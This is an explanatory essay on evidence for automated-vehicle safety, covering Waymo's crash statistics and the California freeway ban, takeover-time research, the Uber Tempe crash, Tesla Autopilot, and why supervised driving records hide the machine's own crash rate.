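In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen criticise the industry's reliance on averages. They treat a lower total of harm as necessary but not sufficient. Among other conditions, the vehicle must also not drive negligently or shift risk onto vulnerable people. Suppose that over 100 million miles, human drivers have 400 injury crashes, 40 of which injure pedestrians, while a robotaxi fleet has 100, 60 of which injure pedestrians. The fleet has 75% fewer injury crashes overall but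 50% more that injure pedestrians, who never chose to ride in a robotaxi.

Negligence concerns individual acts, so a person who runs a red light and kills someone can't use twenty years of clean driving as a defence. Koopman and Widen want the same rule to apply to a computer driver. A fleet's average injury rate can't show whether it passes this test, because a reckless manoeuvre that hurts nobody doesn't raise the rate.

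### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares them with people driving passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same areas:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
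| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the vehicle itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The first row includes only crashes for which a police report recorded an incapacitating injury or a death. The second row includes any crash that injured someone, inside or outside the Waymo, regardless of who was at fault.

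The percentages imply that Waymo's cars had about 3 of these serious crashes where the benchmark predicts 58, and about 183 injury crashes where it predicts 1,024. If the benchmark is exactly right and the counts vary only by chance, the 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 85 to 99 percent for serious crashes and 79 to 85 percent for injury crashes. An earlier peer-reviewed Waymo study covering 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), found 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with a confidence interval of 87 to 99 percent. It sorted crashes into 11 types and found none in which Waymo did significantly worse than human drivers.

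The benchmark is therefore a bigger concern than chance. Waymo has to report every crash that allegedly injures someone, but human drivers often don't report theirs to the police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for this, citing a federal estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the benchmark falls from 3.77 to about 2.56, and the reduction falls from 82 to about 74 percent. The human benchmarks in the other rows aren't corrected this way, so they may understate how often people crash.

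The unit of counting matters even more. Crashes in police records involve about 1.8 vehicles on average. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles, while a collision between a Waymo and a human driver adds one vehicle to Waymo's count. Comparing human crashes per mile with Waymo's crashed vehicles per mile therefore makes people look nearly twice as safe as they are. Waymo's own comparison uses crashed vehicles for both.

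Waymo also weights the benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most, since crowded streets have more crashes. It cannot adjust for the time of day, because the data on human mileage are annual averages. None of its cities gets much snow, so the record provides little evidence of how safe the cars would be in a city like Minneapolis.

Waymo's figures are reassuring on shifted risk. Waymo had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with the 93 predicted by the benchmark. It had 9 for cyclists against a predicted 65, and 8 for motorcyclists against 43. The improvement is smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 injury crashes against a predicted 169, and these now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) explains that when one type of crash falls by a larger percentage than the total, the other types make up a larger share of the crashes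 that remain. The high share of rear-end crashes therefore doesn't by itself show that the cars have become worse at avoiding them.

### The insurers' institute study

Waymo was involved in much of the research behind these comparisons, so an outside check is useful. The main one, by the insurer-funded IIHS, is the source of the widely reported figure of 68 percent fewer crashes.

For the institute's preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, of which 736 were usable accounts of real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. The researchers read each account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, ignoring the vehicle's costly sensors and the company name on its side. They answered yes if an airbag went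 off, and usually answered no if someone complained of pain but then left the scene. They accepted any answer that two of the three researchers agreed on and discussed the remaining cases.

Only 22 percent of the crashes passed, including the cases marked "maybe". Of the crashes that passed, 64 involved driverless Waymos, which had covered about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers, with a confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent for the reduction.

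The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix and 71 percent in Los Angeles, but 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate (by 3 percent in the paper and 4 percent in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026)), based on two crashes. The overall figure holds up after adjusting for the different ways Waymo's and people's miles were spread among these cities. Applying each city's human rate to the miles Waymo drove there gives a reduction of about 67 percent.

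The method depends on judgement, and the researchers knew which vehicles were automated. They checked their judgements against signs of police involvement in the federal data. These appeared in 16 percent of the crashes marked as not reportable, 42 percent of the maybes and 68 percent of the rest. This suggests that the judgements were roughly consistent and that counting the maybes, if anything, made Waymo look worse.

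Teoh and colleagues found an 81 percent reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82 percent, even though the two analyses use very different human benchmarks. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the institute's is 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap. Most of the rest is probably because Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busy streets where its cars work, while the institute averages over the whole urban area. Waymo's crash rate there is lower than the human rate either way, by 90 percent on its own figures and 76 percent on the institute's. It is still 47 percent lower if you compare Waymo's own count, which includes trivial injuries, with the institute's human rate, though that comparison is unfair to Waymo. The evidence that Waymo has a lower injury crash rate than human drivers is therefore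 strong, but anyone who quotes the size of the reduction should say which benchmark it comes from.

Part of the difference in injuries arises because some Waymo cars had no one inside to be hurt. The car was empty in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes, and 25 of those involved only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes with someone aboard. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. That answers most of the objection, but it doesn't account for minor injuries in crashes too gentle to set off an airbag.

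The institute's sample was too small to show much about vulnerable road users. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19 percent above the rate for human drivers, but the uncertainty interval runs from about 0.4 to 3.7 times the human rate. Waymo's later count of 9 injury crashes, compared with a predicted 65, is much better evidence, although no outside researcher has recoded those cases in the same way.

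These findings about Waymo don't apply to other companies. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had 41 driverless crashes that met the institute's test, but it didn't publish enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues warn that, even for Waymo, a lower crash rate than human drivers have does not make a deployment "safe".

### What the mileage can show about deaths

Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths, and the institute's data show why. In the cities studied, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles, or 0.022 times per million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes over their 50 million miles. They were involved in none, but a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would also have had none about one time in three.

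At 271.3 million miles, the same rate predicts about six. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes, but it reports three crashes with a serious injury or a death, so at most three were fatal among the cases for which it obtained police reports. If all three were fatal, a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15 percent of the time, which is too often to rule out luck. If none were fatal, the chance of such a fleet having no fatal crashes would be about 1 in 400. The mileage is therefore almost enough that it could show a difference, but the result would depend on a few crashes and on a human death rate from slightly different years and places.

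Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated their software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Because the test included only crashes that human drivers had, it can't reveal fatal mistakes that only the software would make.

### A record that includes the remote staff

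In these studies, "driverless" means that nobody sat in the driver's seat. Waymo's cars can still request help from a remote assistant, and Waymo says that remote assistance is "part of the reason Waymo has been able to scale its operations safely". If so, 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is a combined rate for the car and Waymo's staff. The rate for the machine alone, *a*, remains unknown.

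The federal crash reports don't reliably show whether remote staff were involved or what they did. The reports have a field for the type of operator, but in the institute's data every crash marked "none" involved a Waymo, and every crash listing only a remote operator or assistant involved a Cruise. Teoh and colleagues note that Waymo is known to use remote assistance too. The field also doesn't distinguish a remote person who steers from one who answers a question.

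People also protect the record less directly. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because its cars were driving into flooded streets. The statistics therefore exclude any miles the cars would have driven through floodwater if people at the company hadn't decided to pause the service.

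To separate the staff's contribution, Waymo would need a log of every request for help, with its time, the answer and what the car did next. It could then replay those moments in simulation with no answer, or with a wrong one, and count the crashes. Comparing crash rates with and without a remote assistant connected would mislead, because the cars ask for help in the hardest places, where crashes are more likely anyway. The institute's researchers want regulators to collect some of the missing data: what was in control immediately before the impact, whether remote staff were driving or advising, and how many miles each company drives in each mode. Waymo points to an independent audit which found that its remote programme follows industry best practice. Such an audit can show that the staff are well trained and organised, but not what the crash rate would be without them.

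### Barred from the freeway

In November 2026 California barred the company with this record from its freeways as a danger to the public.

On 18 May 2026, a year after Waymo began offering freeway rides, its cars drove into closed lanes in the Bay Area. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that seven cars drove between the cones. Elliot Slade, a San Francisco passenger, told CBS News that on a ride that month he saw construction signs, lights and police ahead, and felt the car speed up. He thought he and his fiancée were going to die. The police chased the car, which eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood.

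Waymo stopped its freeway rides and in June recalled its entire fleet of nearly 3,900 vehicles. According to the recall filing that Freedom Bunker quotes, the cars either failed to recognise a construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The cars returned to freeways in July after a software update.

On 5 November three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, another Waymo moved to pass Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately holding traffic back, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any California freeway. The DMV said the vehicles "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because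 they kept entering zones where people were working.

Waymo replied that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the construction zones. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, but continued to provide more than half a million trips a week on surface streets. The order has no end date and was still in force when the DMV made it public on 17 November. Before lifting it, the department wants evidence that the cars can detect construction zones and emergency vehicles, and respond properly to them.

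Waymo's best-known figure, 82 percent fewer injury crashes, is not evidence about the freeways covered by the order, because it describes only surface streets. Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven too few miles on them. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* also reports that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, based on the paper's own analysis of federal data.

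The incursions would not have changed the figure even if it had covered freeways, because Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched the car. A robotaxi that passes a road worker at high speed without contact is not counted. The count also leaves out an earlier problem, in which some Waymo vehicles drove past school buses with flashing red lights and extended stop arms, leading the company to recall about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025.

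Averages are also less reassuring when every car runs the same software, because the cars can all make the same mistake. If a drunk driver enters a road closure, the next driver is probably sober. Three Waymos entered the same closure, so a crew that had just jumped clear of the first would still have had two more to avoid. The workers at risk got nothing from the ride, and Koopman and Widen object to shifting risk in this way. A person who drove between the cones would have committed an offence, even with a clean licence.

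For a safety case, the failed repair may be the most serious part. Waymo must have been confident that the update had dealt with construction zones when it sent the cars back in July, but within four months it was proved wrong. Until the company can explain why its tests missed the remaining fault, its evidence for the next repair will also be hard to trust.

The DMV's order seems the better decision, though someone who cares only about total harm could still oppose it. People who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway may now go with a human driver, and if Waymo turned out to be as good on freeways as it is on city streets, the ban would cause injuries. The DMV's public explanation also gave no figure for how often human drivers enter closed lanes, so it doesn't establish that Waymo is worse than people in this respect. These points are fair, but they assume a freeway record that doesn't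 exist yet. Collecting one without restrictions would expose road crews to a known fault until there were enough miles, or enough injuries, to settle the question.

In July 2026, NHTSA warned about driverless vehicles that obstruct emergency responders. Crash data don't include delayed ambulances, so a company can't answer this complaint by citing crash-free miles. It would have to separately count how often its cars block responders and show how quickly the cars get out of the way.

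Remote assistants are little help with the construction-zone fault, because a car that doesn't recognise a closure won't send them a request. Waymo told CBS News that it will keep using specialists behind the wheel for its freeway tests.

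## Can a person watching a machine step in in time?

Waymo keeps specialists behind the wheel as safety drivers during its freeway tests. If the software overlooks a closed lane, they get no warning. They have to see the cones, realise that the car isn't going to slow down, and brake. Someone who drives past roadworks well every day may still be poor at this, because a driver has to watch the road to steer, while a supervisor may go for hours without having to act on anything they see.

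### Bainbridge's ironies

The problem is older than automated cars. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described it in industrial plants and on flight decks. She argues that designers who want to eliminate human operators because they think them unreliable also make mistakes, which can be a major source of trouble. These designers also leave the operators whatever tasks nobody knew how to automate, along with the jobs of watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

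Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overcorrects and makes it swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching may perform like a beginner. Operators also usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

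It also requires two kinds of knowledge. One is how the plant behaves, which people learn by operating it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never learn the same things. The first owners of level 2 cars had likewise driven for years without that automation, but their children may not have.

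A person taking over also needs to know what is happening now. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly can't do this. Similarly, a commuter who looks up from an email to take over a car has to find out whether there is a motorcycle in the blind spot, which someone who had been driving might already know.

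Bainbridge thought the monitoring job was even stranger. A company installs a computer because it does the work better than the operator, then asks the operator to check it. The operator cannot verify the computer's decisions as fast as it makes them, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. This problem is less serious on the road than in a chemical plant, because a supervisor can see that the car is about to hit a bus without knowing how the software estimated the bus's length.

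Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a car starts pulling to one side, a lane-keeping system may correct the steering so smoothly that the driver notices nothing until the system reaches its limit. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

Her advice depends on how quickly someone or something must respond to a failure. If there are several minutes, an operator can work out what has happened and shut the plant down by hand. If there are only seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response. If nobody can provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she would not build the plant. For somewhat slower failures, a well-rehearsed manual response may give operators more time, but they need frequent practice on a realistic simulator to maintain that skill.

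Braking for a lorry is among the most practised reactions, at least for people who still do most of their own driving. But the driver in the earlier example had only about 1.4 seconds to brake.

Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation may need the most operator training, because its operators get the least practice. Yet drivers are not required to take a course before buying a level 2 car.

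### Watching for something that rarely happens

Bainbridge took her evidence on attention from the psychologist Norman Mackworth. In his best-known experiments, people watched a pointer move around a plain clock face in equal steps and had to report when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed more of these jumps as the session went on, and much of the increase came within the first half hour.

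Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She called monitoring for unlikely faults "humanly impossible", but a decline in detection doesn't justify so strong a claim. A supervisor whose catch rate falls from 0.9 to 0.7 still prevents most of the crashes, and a rate of 0.7 could still be well above break-even in the formula for a backup's value.

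A road is also more varied than a clock face, which may help people stay awake. But most of what happens on it is unrelated to any failure of the car, so a driver might notice the scenery and the traffic and still miss the moment when the car should have started braking.

Some obvious ways to keep a person attentive don't work well. Plants made operators write a log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A car that checks for hands on the wheel has much the same weakness, because a driver can rest a hand there while thinking about something else. Bainbridge also warned against staging failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the computer. This makes the catch rate awkward to measure in ordinary use, since a company that stages enough failures to measure drivers' attention may also change it.

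### How long a takeover takes

A fallback-ready user doesn't have to keep watch, so the main question is how quickly they can start driving again. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies containing 520 average takeover times. They measured takeover time from the request, or from when the hazard appeared if there was no request, until the person braked, steered or pressed a button.

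The average time people take to respond depends heavily on how much time the researchers allow. In one study, people who had to brake for a bright red stop sign took an average of 0.87 seconds. In another, people given a 60-second countdown took an average of 19.8 seconds.

*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reviewed 25 earlier studies and found the same pattern. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, drivers took 2.96 seconds on average to take over. They averaged 1.14 seconds when they had 3 seconds before the automation reached its limit, and 3.04 seconds when they had 7.

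At 30 metres per second, or 108 km/h, a car covers 90 metres during a 3-second takeover and 300 metres during a 10-second one. It would have to recognise an unexpected stationary obstacle from at least 300 metres away to give the person ten seconds' warning. A prototype that Uber was testing in 2018 had a laser scanner with a range of just over 100 metres and radar with a range of 180 metres, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Newer sensors may have a longer range, and a map can show an approaching motorway exit from any distance. But a car that detects a hazard late has to be able to brake without waiting for the person.

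Zhang and colleagues found that people took over faster in urgent situations and when they were not holding a device or looking at something unrelated to driving. They also took over faster when the request included a sound or vibration than when it was only visual or there was no request. People were faster if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. Age had no consistent effect.

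The result about earlier takeovers suggests that people may react faster in experiments than they would in ordinary use. Participants know they are in a study of automated driving, and some have just practised. An owner might get their first urgent request to take over after months of uneventful commuting. Almost all the studies also used driving simulators, where a crash can't injure anyone.

Average takeover times don't show how long the slowest drivers take. In the 14 studies that reported both figures, the mean was about 12 percent higher than the median because a few slow responses pulled it up. Two of the researchers, Martens and Zhang (2020), warned in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that some people could take much longer than average, and that collisions occur among these outliers. If nine drivers in ten take over within 4 seconds and the tenth needs 12, the average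 is below 5 seconds, but a car that allows 7 seconds still gives one driver in ten too little time.

Eriksson and Stanton also ran their own experiment to study this spread. They put 26 drivers aged 20 to 52 in a simulator at 70 mph and had them either monitor the car or read a newspaper until it asked them to take over. Eureka Magazine reports that they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 57 metres in the shortest of those times and 771 metres in the longest. Drivers who were reading took longer, and their times varied more. In *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the University of Southampton urged designers to consider the whole range as well as the average.

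That driver may have been able to respond in less than 25.7 seconds, since nothing in the experiment was urgent and someone with plenty of time may finish reading a paragraph before taking over. But designers can't assume that every slow response is deliberate, especially if the car's owner has learned that most requests to take over can wait.

The UN's ten-second minimum fits the earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues discuss. According to one, less than 7 seconds is insufficient for a fully distracted driver. According to another, 10 seconds seems adequate, though the driver's state and the traffic also matter. Ten seconds is probably enough for most people to start driving, but a level 3 car still needs a way to stop safely if the driver doesn't take over in time.

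### Taking the wheel before understanding the road

Takeover time is measured up to the person's first action, whether or not it is the right one. To take over, a person has to notice the request, look at the road, work out what is happening, choose a response, and move their hands and feet, but they can do some of this out of order. An experiment would record a fast takeover even if a startled driver grabbed the wheel in a second and swerved around a stopped car into the path of a car in the next lane.

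People who have more time to take over tend to do so more slowly but better, according to one of the reviews that Zhang and colleagues describe. A company that advertises short takeover times may therefore be describing hurried takeovers. The meta-analysis measured only time, so it does not show how often this happens.

Studies of driving quality suggest that people need more notice than an average of about 3 seconds implies. *Keeping the Driver in the Loop* (Banks, Shaw and Large) describes an experiment that gave drivers 4, 6 or 8 seconds' warning. With 8 seconds, their performance did not differ significantly from manual driving. Another study recommended 7 seconds. These results are encouraging for planned handovers, but finding no significant difference in one experiment doesn't prove that drivers had recovered completely.

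Steering can take much longer to settle. Banks and colleagues cite research in which drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane after taking over, which is more than a kilometre at 30 metres per second. This unsteadiness resembles the overcorrection that Bainbridge described in plant operators who were out of practice. Banks and colleagues also cite work that found most errors in the seconds immediately after the takeover, which simply timing the takeover would miss.

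A supervising driver or safety driver should be able to step in sooner because they are supposed to be watching the road already, but they may not be.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber was testing a Volvo that it had fitted with a prototype automated driving system. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph along a main road in Tempe, Arizona, as Elaine Herzberg walked across with a bicycle, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The safety driver had been streaming a television show on her phone, and prosecutors later charged her.

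The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and its inward-facing camera:

| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the safety driver did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Had just looked down towards her phone |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object | Looked down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looked down |
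| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, at first a stationary one | Looked down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around her | Looked down |
| 1.2 | Identified a bicycle directly in its path and suppressed braking for one second | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gradually | Was looking at the road |
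| 0.02 | Disengaged when the safety driver steered | Began steering |

The safety driver did not brake until 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software detected Herzberg early enough, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was moving across the road. Uber had also not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, even though its safety drivers routinely encountered people doing so.

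Uber added the one-second delay because it was worried about false alarms. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very sudden change in braking, the software waited a second before braking so that it could check the hazard or the safety driver could take control. It did not alert the safety driver when the delay began. In Tempe, the car travelled about 19 metres during the delay.

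When the one-second delay ended, the software could no longer prevent the crash with the braking Uber allowed. In that case, it was designed to alert the safety driver and slow gently, and not to brake as hard as allowed just to lessen the impact. The design left the hardest part of the task to the driver and alerted them when almost no time remained, much as Bainbridge might have predicted.

The car had another possible backup in Volvo's own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever the ADS was driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

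The NTSB estimated that an attentive safety driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin responding. The street lighting was adequate and nothing blocked the view. The board concluded that such a driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have been a poor substitute for attention, because a distracted driver might have needed most of that time to look up and understand the alert.

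Fading attention in Mackworth's sense does not explain the crash well. The car had been on public roads for about 39 minutes, and the show had been streaming the whole time. While the car was moving, the safety driver spent 34 percent of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where the phone was. On an earlier pass along the same stretch, she looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds. She had completed the route 73 times with the automation on, and probably did not expect anything to happen.

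The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", meaning that people monitor a system less carefully when it seldom fails. In the research it reviewed, people were worse at detecting failures in more reliable systems. That supports the earlier worry that the catch rate may fall as the machine improves, but doesn't show how fast it falls in a car. Streaming a television show is also a choice, and an employer can forbid it and check for it.

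Responding to a takeover request is different from supervising. About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and the safety driver took control 3 seconds later, although the show was already streaming. She could respond to an alert but wasn't watching the road when there was no alert.

She had taken Uber's three-week training course, which included closed-track exercises with motorised dummies that stepped into the road. The course taught safety drivers to keep their hands near the wheel and a foot over the brake. Uber had never reprimanded her and had given her a performance award the previous quarter.

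Uber banned its safety drivers from using phones and had a camera pointed at them, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. In a period of less than a year before the Tempe crash, the company used the recordings to identify 18 drivers who had broken the ban. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. Managers therefore knew that drivers were using phones, but investigators found no sign that anyone had checked recordings of the safety driver involved in the crash.

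Uber had also removed a second employee from each car about five months earlier. This person sat in the passenger seat, monitored the car's path on a laptop and noted unusual events. A new tablet made the notes easier to enter, so Uber gave both jobs to the safety driver, which let it put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including Cruise, used two people in each car.

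The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's oversight of testing. Uber had no dedicated safety division or formal safety plan. It relied on safety drivers to make up for known gaps in its software, but had done little to check whether they were paying attention.

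### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla relies on its customers for the same job. Its Autopilot is a level 2 system, so the owner has to supervise it, and no employer trains owners or can dismiss them.

The first fatal Autopilot crash to attract intense scrutiny happened near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, when a Tesla Model S hit a lorry crossing its path. Neither the car nor the driver braked. Banks and colleagues report that the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of a 37-minute journey. Hands on the wheel are an imperfect sign of attention, but a driver who was watching should have reacted to the lorry.

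Two federal agencies investigated the crash. Banks and colleagues report that NHTSA concluded human error was the main cause. They object to investigating crashes this way, by checking each part of the system separately and then blaming the person if the parts worked as designed. The NTSB included driver inattention and overreliance on the automation in the probable cause of this crash and of another Tesla crash, in Culver City, California, in January 2018. After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked six manufacturers of level 2 systems to find better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged and alert those who weren't.

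NHTSA later moved closer to this view. In 2021 it opened a broader investigation after Teslas using Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen their warnings to drivers, and NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024. It concluded that Autopilot's checks on drivers' attention were too weak given how freely people could use the system. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part, and opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had been enough.

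These cases, like the two BlueCruise crashes, are weak evidence about the catch rate because the investigators started with crashes. IIHS, the insurers' institute, has better evidence about ordinary use. In one of its trials, 20 volunteers drove cars with driver-assistance systems for a month. Those whose cars helped with steering as well as speed became more likely to take their hands off the wheel or turn to something else as they got used to the system. The study was small, and signs of disengagement are not the same as missed hazards. But the drivers' behavior changed within weeks, in the direction that Sparrow and Howard predicted.

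In a later month-long study, IIHS also found that Tesla drivers adapted to attention reminders. They learned to respond before the reminders escalated, then went on doing other things between them. Response times alone would have made the drivers look more attentive than they were.

### Training, shifts, cameras and a second person

People can sometimes be good backups. *The ironies of human factors*, a 2025 reply to Bainbridge, objects to treating human variability mainly as a liability and argues that few of the field's usual solutions would work without people's ability to adapt. The Tempe crash supports this in one way, since anyone looking at Herzberg would have seen a woman pushing a bicycle, however the software classified her.

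Uber's earlier record also contains some evidence for safety drivers. Its cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and none of the 37 crashes and incidents it recorded in automated mode from September 2016 until the fatal crash involved a car hitting a pedestrian. The software sometimes handled people crossing the road, so we can't tell from this record how often a safety driver prevented a collision. In one of the 37, a safety driver swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle that had entered the car's lane, and hit a parked car. Judged by crash counts alone, this would look like a failure by the safety driver, although the swerve may have prevented a head-on collision.

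After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, retrained its staff, and installed a camera that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the safety driver looked away for several seconds. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, down from as many as ten, with a break after two. The NTSB said that the second person and the real-time monitoring began to address the weaknesses in oversight, but it did not measure whether they helped people catch more of the cars' errors.

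Even a good record after these changes would not have shown which of them worked. Uber also improved the software, restored Volvo's emergency braking, and cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph on a one-mile loop. Lower speed gives a person more time, however attentive they are. The Tempe car came out of the last bend 243 feet from the point of impact and covered that distance in roughly 3.9 seconds. At a steady 25 mph, it would have taken about 6.6 seconds.

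The experimental evidence for training is strongest for fallback-ready users. Zhang and colleagues' finding that people respond faster after an earlier takeover suggests that an owner would benefit from practising responses to a few takeover requests before relying on a level 3 car. The finding doesn't show how long the benefit lasts, and it offers little evidence about supervising drivers, who have to notice a failure without a request. Training can teach these drivers where the automation is weak, but Uber's experience suggests that it can't be relied on to keep them watching the road.

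Shorter shifts make sense for reducing fatigue, but there is little evidence that they prevent inattention. The NTSB found no sign that the safety driver in Tempe was tired, and a two-hour limit would not have ended her drive before the crash. Bainbridge thought nobody could watch effectively for more than half an hour when little happens. Swapping drivers that often would be expensive, and nobody seems to have shown that it would prevent crashes.

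Cameras that watch the driver can detect a phone or a long glance away. In Tempe, a chime after several seconds would probably have interrupted the safety driver's 26.5-second look down earlier in the trip. But her last look down began only about 6 seconds before the impact, so a chime might have come too late. A supervisor can follow up with employees and remove one who keeps looking away, but an owner gets only the warning and perhaps a temporary loss of the feature. A camera also cannot detect whether someone facing the road has understood what is on it. Cameras therefore probably raise the catch rate most among people who would otherwise be looking at something else, and much less among those who are daydreaming.

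A second person watching the machine helps less when both people tend to miss the same things. If each catches 70 percent of the machine's would-be crashes and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3), so together they catch 91 percent. But if 20 percent of would-be crashes happen in glare that blinds both people, and each misses one in eight of the others, the pair catches only about 79 percent, even though each person alone still catches 70 percent.

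Even that is optimistic, because the passenger usually has no brake pedal. They have to shout, and the driver has to understand and act, which may take longer than the 1.4 seconds available in the example of the lorry. The pair might also watch less carefully because each trusts the other. A second person probably helps more by discouraging misconduct. The NTSB thought that the second employee in Uber's cars had also reminded the driver of their responsibilities, and the safety driver in Tempe probably would not have watched a television show with a colleague beside her. However, carmakers can't provide a second employee in every car they sell.

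## What a safety record earned under supervision proves

A carmaker with a supervised system on the road has a record of billions of miles driven by its customers, which no test programme can match. Because those customers were correcting the car all along, a count of crashes leaves out the ones they prevented. A low count therefore doesn't show that the car is ready to drive alone, though the company will be tempted to claim that it does.

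### One crash rate, two unknowns

If we ignore the few crashes that supervisors cause, the combined crash rate is *a*(1 − *q*), where *a* is the machine's own rate and *q* is the supervisor's catch rate. An outsider can measure the combined rate, but that doesn't reveal *a* or *q*. Suppose a supervised fleet has 0.2 serious crashes per million miles. Any of these machines could be driving it:

| Machine alone (*a*) | Catch rate (*q*) | Combined rate | Increase if the supervisors leave |
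|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 10 times |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.2 | 100 times |

More miles won't distinguish between the three rows. A record ten times as long would measure the 0.2 more precisely but still fit all of them, including the bottom one, where the machine is poor and its good record is due to alert people.

A low combined rate is good evidence that the car is safe under supervision, provided future drivers are about as attentive as the ones who produced the record. By itself, it doesn't support the claim that the car is safe without an attentive driver.

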